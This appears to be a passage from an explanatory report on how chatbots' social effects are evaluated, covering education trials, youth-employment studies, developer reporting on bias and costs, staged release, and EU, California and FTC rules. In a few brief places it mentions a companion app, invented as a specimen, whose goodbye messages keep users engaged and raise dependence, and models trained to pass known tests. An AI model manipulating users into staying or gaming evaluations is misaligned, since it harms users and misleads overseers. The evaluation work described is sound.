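The averages don't show how unequal the effects were across students. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation that a student started above average. A student who started one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained about 0.06, and one who started one standard deviation above average about 0.45. In Maryland, the estimated loss for students whose parents had not been to university was more than twice that of other students.

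The Sierra Leone and Tennessee results may also be closer than they look, because the 95% interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes Tennessee's 0.06 to 0.08. To find out which difference in setting matters, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by randomly assigning some Tennessee classes to teacher-led sessions with Khanmigo.

### Jobs for young workers

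Nobody can randomly assign AI to half of a country's employers, so research on jobs relies on comparisons between occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do. For workers aged 22 to 25, with November 2022 set to 100, employment changed as follows:

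| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

shortfall = 1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment among young people fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% does not mean that AI eliminated a fifth of their jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

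Some of the evidence suggests that AI contributed to the declines. Workers over 35 in the same exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, which counts against a general slump. The declines were also concentrated where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

Other evidence makes the parallel trends assumption doubtful. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It started falling back before ChatGPT existed and had returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the further fall of about 17 points that followed, but the groups had clearly not been moving in parallel.

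Education makes the effect harder to isolate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. The data do not show which figure is better. The adjustment rightly removes any harm the pandemic did to graduates' prospects, but it also removes part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university.

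The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but 2 in a large government survey, which was within the survey's margin of error. The payroll sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

Comparisons between occupations can also count the same person twice. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a shop, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one, so the gap widens although total employment has not changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often existing workers switched between exposure groups, but that doesn't rule out a change in people's choice of first job. They describe their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

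A before-and-after study of only the jobs exposed to AI would be even less reliable. Hiring rates in the payroll records have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure, so such a study could attribute to AI a decline that partly has other causes.

Evaluators can also ask employers what they expect. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These answers are forecasts and do not measure jobs already lost.

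The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) calls AI's total effect on employment uncertain. AI can replace some workers while making others more productive and so increasing demand for them. The French Treasury adds that too little time has passed for studies to determine the total effect and that firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

### What ethnography adds

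Payroll records can show that a firm hired fewer people, but not how its staff rearranged the work. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered staff AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

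Employees took on tasks that other people used to do. Product managers and designers, for example, began writing code, which engineers then had to check and correct. Much of this extra work came through informal messages or quick conversations at someone's desk. Staff also sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving, so work spread into their breaks.

A survey of the product managers might have recorded a gain in productivity but missed the extra work for the engineers. The company's records might have missed it too, since nobody would log a brief request for help as a task. Ethnographers can find such work because they don't have to decide in advance what to count.

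Ranganathan and Ye studied only one company, so we can't tell from their work how common this is, and without a comparison group they could not rule out other reasons for the heavier workload. But an evaluator could use their account to choose a measure, such as the hours engineers spend correcting colleagues' code. A firm could then introduce the tools to randomly chosen teams and compare those hours between teams with and without them, including the hours of engineers who don't use the tools themselves.

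### Assigning an effect to one product

Most of this evidence concerns AI in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured occupations' exposure to AI using ratings of what language models can do and data on how people use Claude, but neither measure shows which product an employer had bought. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could link their result to ChatGPT more confidently because it had few rivals in early 2023. A similar study today would have to separate ChatGPT's effects from those of Claude, Gemini and many other chatbots that people use for the same tasks.

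Dividing an effect by market share is tempting but can mislead. Take the forum that lost 2,000 questions, and suppose chatbot A handles 60% of the programming questions that people now ask chatbots. Its share of the loss would be 1,200 questions, if a question to A replaces a forum post as often as a question to any other chatbot. Now suppose A closes, and 90% of its users' questions go to a rival:

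questions that return to the forum = 1,200 × 10% = 120

Both figures are useful. The 1,200 describes A's part in what has happened, while the 120 estimates what a regulator would achieve by withdrawing A alone. A company could cite the second figure to argue that its product makes almost no difference. Each of its competitors could argue the same, even though their products together had reduced the number of questions on the forum by 2,000.

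A sudden change to one product can help isolate its effect. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. The recovery shows how people adapt to losing a product, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of using ChatGPT for years.

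Google updated Gemini about six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, so even that trial's gain came from two versions of the model. Google and Fab AI accepted this because ordinary classrooms would also get the update. The result is better evidence about a way of teaching with Gemini than about either version.

Developers can study their own products more easily than outsiders can. A company could introduce a new feature in randomly chosen schools or regions a few months before the rest, then compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, including people who don't use the feature. This would measure what the feature adds where other chatbots are already available, but not the combined effect of all chatbots, which no single company can test by changing its own product.

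## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Schools, regulators and customers can act on evidence about a chatbot's effects only if someone publishes it. A developer's evaluation of its own system is called first-party, and an evaluation by anyone else is called third-party. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares how much detail each kind provides. It examines the reports that developers released with 186 models, as well as 248 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and public rankings. Of these later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties.

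The researchers scored the material on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues list for base systems, using a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the report contains | Invented example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific about the category | – |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our model for bias." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 4 on BBQ." |
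| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation | The score, the prompts, the marking rules and the test's limitations |

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn 1 point for technical details from which a reader might estimate those costs, such as chip type and training time. Two people independently scored 390 items and gave the same score 85% of the time.

First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the material. They scored every developer's report in all seven categories, so any category a report didn't address counted as 0. But they found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a paper that ignored privacy could not lower the third-party average for privacy.

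The published data allow a rough correction. Developers' release-time reports averaged about 0.56. The published average of 0.77 is higher, presumably because it includes reports that developers added later. Of the 1,302 release-time scores, 873 were zeros, and without them the average rises to about 1.7. Developers who discuss a subject therefore still give less detail than outsiders, but much of the difference comes from subjects they don't mention at all.

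| Category | Developers' release-time reports that cover it | Third-party evaluations of individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8.06% | 0 |

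Outsiders fill the gaps in what developers report about bias and hate speech, but not about the people who label data and moderate content. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned these workers.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for the latest one in the study. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The first figure covers only four models, but comparisons within the same companies also showed a decline. The average score for bias reporting declined less steadily and recovered to 1.09 in the final quarter. The data end in 2025, so they don't cover newer documents such as Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

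The scores measure how much detail a developer reports, not the quality of its evaluations. A developer could earn 3 points for a full account of a bias test that is a poor guide to how its chatbot writes stories or screens job applicants. The study also leaves out effects on society, such as changes in trust or employment, and a developer could score 3 in every category without studying any users.

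### Why developers leave evidence out

To understand the gaps, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society group. One company employee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The interviewees gave different reasons for different gaps. Toxic output can embarrass a company's customers, so firms already treat it as a business risk. Bias gets less attention, and one employee said that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Emissions are also hard to calculate because they depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and some firms that rent out computing power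 won't reveal where their data centres are. Interviewees attributed the gap on moderation labour to a lack of attention and good measures.

These explanations are plausible, but ten people are too few to establish how common each motive is. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and further referrals, and seven worked in the United States. Interviewers were also instructed to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking about the causes, so the answers are interpretations of the decline, not independent evidence that it happened.

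The motives suggest different remedies. A standard template would help a developer that doesn't know what to report, but would do little for one that fears bad publicity. For the second kind of developer, Reuel and colleagues suggest legally protecting companies that report in good faith and making some disclosures compulsory. They warn that more reporting could encourage superficial compliance and burden small developers.

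How soon findings are published also matters. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out about a year and a half after the model did. By then, a school or company might already have built its work around the product.

### Who can supply which evidence

Only developers can say authoritatively where their training data came from, how much computing power they used, and who moderated the content. They also hold the users' conversations and the results of internal experiments. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, recruit its users, and study people who never use it, but they can't work out from its answers how much data labellers were paid.

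Weidinger and colleagues divide the main responsibility for evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. For a homework chatbot, the division might look like this:

| Layer | Who has the main responsibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The company that develops the model | Test whether it explains fractions correctly |
| Human interaction | The company that builds the application | Run a trial of what students remember a month later |
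| Systemic impact | Governments, researchers and other third parties | Compare exam results and teachers' workloads across schools |

One company often develops both the model and the application, and then it has both duties. The division is also not strict. Independent auditors should test capabilities too, and an application's usage data can help reveal its wider effects.

Researchers at a large developer made the proposal, which gives the hardest and slowest work mainly to others. They rightly argue that governments have a duty to protect the public over the long term. But a ministry can't compare schools with and without a feature unless the company reveals which schools had it. Developers must therefore have a duty to share the data needed for systemic evaluation.

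Weidinger and colleagues also want some tests kept from developers, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. They recommend that evaluators work separately from developers, have enough staff and computing power, and report to decision-makers before a release. The evaluators' results should be grounds for delaying a launch or suspending a product already in use. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update shows that a company can do this quickly.

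### Three phases of evaluation

Wang and colleagues propose a three-phase plan to change how companies develop and release chatbots, so that evaluation can influence decisions before a product becomes hard to withdraw.

**Joint design.** Before building a system, developers work with social scientists and the groups it is likely to affect. Focus groups with teachers, for example, could have warned OpenAI that schools would need a way to recognise AI-written essays. The participants might also decide that a narrow tool would solve their problem with less disruption than a general chatbot.

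In a staged release, a limited group uses the system first, as in a drug trial. The developer chooses populations that the product is likely to affect heavily and studies how they use it in ordinary settings. After a wider release, the developer stays in contact with these groups so that they can report problems that a thumbs-down button would not convey.

In a long-term study, researchers follow groups and institutions for years, combining first-hand observation with statistics. They compare what happened with what the developer predicted before release, and use the results to plan later products.

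Each phase has drawbacks. Joint design takes time before there is a product to sell. Long-term studies need continuing fieldwork in several places. Under staged release, the developer still decides who takes part and on what terms. Some marginalised communities may also be more optimistic about technology, which could affect how they judge its risks. Wang and colleagues accept that their approach will slow AI development and consider this a necessary trade-off. They also want social scientists to have real power over decisions, since a company could otherwise collect their findings and ignore them.

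A small release also can't reveal effects that depend on mass use, such as what happens to university admissions when every applicant has a chatbot. Staged release is most useful for problems that appear within a classroom, clinic or workplace, and evaluators still have to monitor the wider effects later.

### The developers' case for wide release

OpenAI described its approach to ChatGPT as "deploy, get feedback, and refine". The case for this approach is that nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose product. A panel of teachers may foresee that students will use a chatbot to cheat, but not that someone will treat it as a partner. Wide release exposes the product to millions of situations, and the company can update the software when something goes wrong. Releasing it widely also lets people benefit sooner.

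Weidinger and colleagues describe a dilemma that partly supports this view. Early evaluation can do more to shape a technology, but later evaluation gives more accurate information. They note that the problem is less severe for software because developers can change it after release, at some cost.

Updating a chatbot doesn't undo the effects it has already had on people. Companies also learn only from the feedback they collect, and users' ratings won't show harm to their colleagues.

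The two positions overlap, because staged release is also a way of learning from use. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own researchers wrote about its benefits in 2019. A company could reasonably release a feature widely when any harm would be minor, quick to detect and easy to reverse. Doing so with a companion chatbot for teenagers is much harder to justify, because the chatbot's effects may be serious and take months to appear.

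### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots mostly require companies to take precautions, disclose information or report incidents. Few require them to measure what happens to people.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

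A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how providers can comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Act therefore comes closer to requiring evidence of social effects than the American measures below. But it doesn't require a trial with users or a study of an institution, and a provider could rely heavily on tests of the model.

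#### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers chatbots designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must give extra protection to users they know to be minors. From July 2027, the law as enacted also requires them to report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services.

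The number of referrals a chatbot makes is evidence about its behaviour, not its effect. If referrals rise from 5,000 to 10,000, the chatbot may be harming more people, attracting more users or recognising distress more reliably. To interpret the change, an evaluator would need the number of users, the share of distressed users the chatbot missed, and some information about what happened after the referrals.

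California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions. Researchers could compare teenagers' sleep or loneliness before and after the limits begin, in California and in similar states without them.

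#### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry concerns social effects, but the orders don't require companies to run studies they haven't already done.

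A year later, on 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports. Investigators can obtain internal records that academics can't, though they may never publish them.

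### A specimen report

A useful report on a social effect can be short. The example below, including all its figures, is invented. It concerns a companion app with 400,000 adult users a month. When a user says goodbye, the app sends messages encouraging them to stay. As in the earlier questionnaire, "dependence" means that using the app displaces something the person values, such as sleep, and that the person shows at least one other sign, such as a failed attempt to cut down.

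| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The goodbye messages increase dependence among adult users. |
| Evidence | A survey of randomly chosen users, a randomised trial, and interviews with 40 users' partners. |
| Rate | Of 2,000 users invited to the survey, 1,200 replied and 72 met the definition: 6.0% (95% interval 4.7% to 7.3%). |
| Cause | The trial randomly assigned 8,000 users to keep or lose the messages. After eight weeks, 3,000 people in each group answered the questionnaire. Dependence was 6.0% with the messages and 4.0% without them, a difference of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1). |
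| Who bears it | The difference was 3.5 points among people who live alone and 1.2 among others. Some partners reported losing time together. |
| Uncertainty | Users described their own behaviour, and a quarter of those in the trial did not answer. The gap between people who live alone and others could be due to chance. The partners were volunteers, so the interviews give no rate. The study excluded minors. |
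| Trigger | Before the trial, the company agreed to remove the messages if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.5 points. It does, so the company will remove them within 14 days and repeat the survey after three months. |

The 6.0% in the survey is the share of users who are dependent, whatever the reason. The trial estimates how much of this the messages cause:

400,000 × 0.02 = 8,000 additional dependent users

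The interval around the trial result gives a range of 3,600 to 12,400. These totals depend on the assumption that the people who completed the trial resemble the app's other users.

The survey's 6.0% is also less certain than its interval suggests, because 800 of the 2,000 people invited didn't reply. If none of them were dependent, the rate among everyone invited would be 3.6% (72 ÷ 2,000). If the 800 were twice as likely to be dependent as those who answered, it would be 8.4%. Publishing the number of invitations lets readers make this check.

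The threshold of 0.5 points corresponds to 2,000 users. Research can't prove that this threshold is right, so the company has to defend it as a value judgement. Setting it in advance prevents managers from choosing a more convenient one after they see the result. A fuller report would include the questionnaire, the results for people who dropped out, and the name of the person responsible for removing the messages.

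This report would fall outside Reuel and colleagues' scoring because it measures an effect on people rather than a property of the base model. A reporting standard that copied their seven categories would need another section for such findings.

### Whether the product should be a chatbot at all

The specimen compares two versions of the same companion app, so it can't show whether users would have been better off with a different kind of product. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chatbot is a design choice with its own social consequences. Their argument implies an objection to much chatbot evaluation, which takes that choice for granted and helps companies improve products that perhaps should not have been chatbots.

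They trace many harms to the conversational form. A search engine shows several sources that the user has to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer and doesn't show what it left out. Users who want another view have to know how to ask for it. The friendly tone encourages trust, and a user who asks for homework help can end up sharing their feelings in the same chat. As employers and investors commit to chatbots, other tools receive less money and become harder to find.

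Ghosh and colleagues would like more AI tools that do a defined task without conversation. Users might adjust a result with sliders, explore a simulation, or inspect the sources behind a recommendation. The researchers also suggest improving chatbots, for example by having them offer several perspectives on questions with no single answer.

Evaluators can meet part of this objection by comparing the chatbot with other designs instead of assuming that a chatbot is the right one. A trial of medical advice could give one group a chatbot and another a structured form that uses the same model, asks fixed questions and lists possible causes with their sources. A third group could use whatever they normally use. If the structured form led to better decisions than the chatbot, the conversational design would be a likely cause, because the model was the same.

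The comparison matters because not every harm comes from conversation. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish harms arising from the model, the interface and the wider deployment. An image generator with buttons also uses electricity, and its developer may still underpay the people who label its data. They accept that specialised tools would reproduce those harms if built with the same concentration of computing power and the same labour practices. If language models tend to produce the same few ideas, replacing the chat window with a slider may not increase variety either.

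They also acknowledge that conversation benefits some people with disabilities, language learners and others who find ordinary software difficult, but they object to making it the default for almost everything. They say researchers still need to study the long-term effects and test the alternatives, which requires the same methods as evaluating a chatbot.

Part of the objection still holds. A company that sells a chatbot has little reason to pay for a trial that might favour a product it doesn't make, and nobody can test a tool that was never built. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose public funding for alternatives and purchasing rules that favour task-specific systems. A health service could apply this idea by requiring bidders to test a chatbot against a simpler tool before it buys either.
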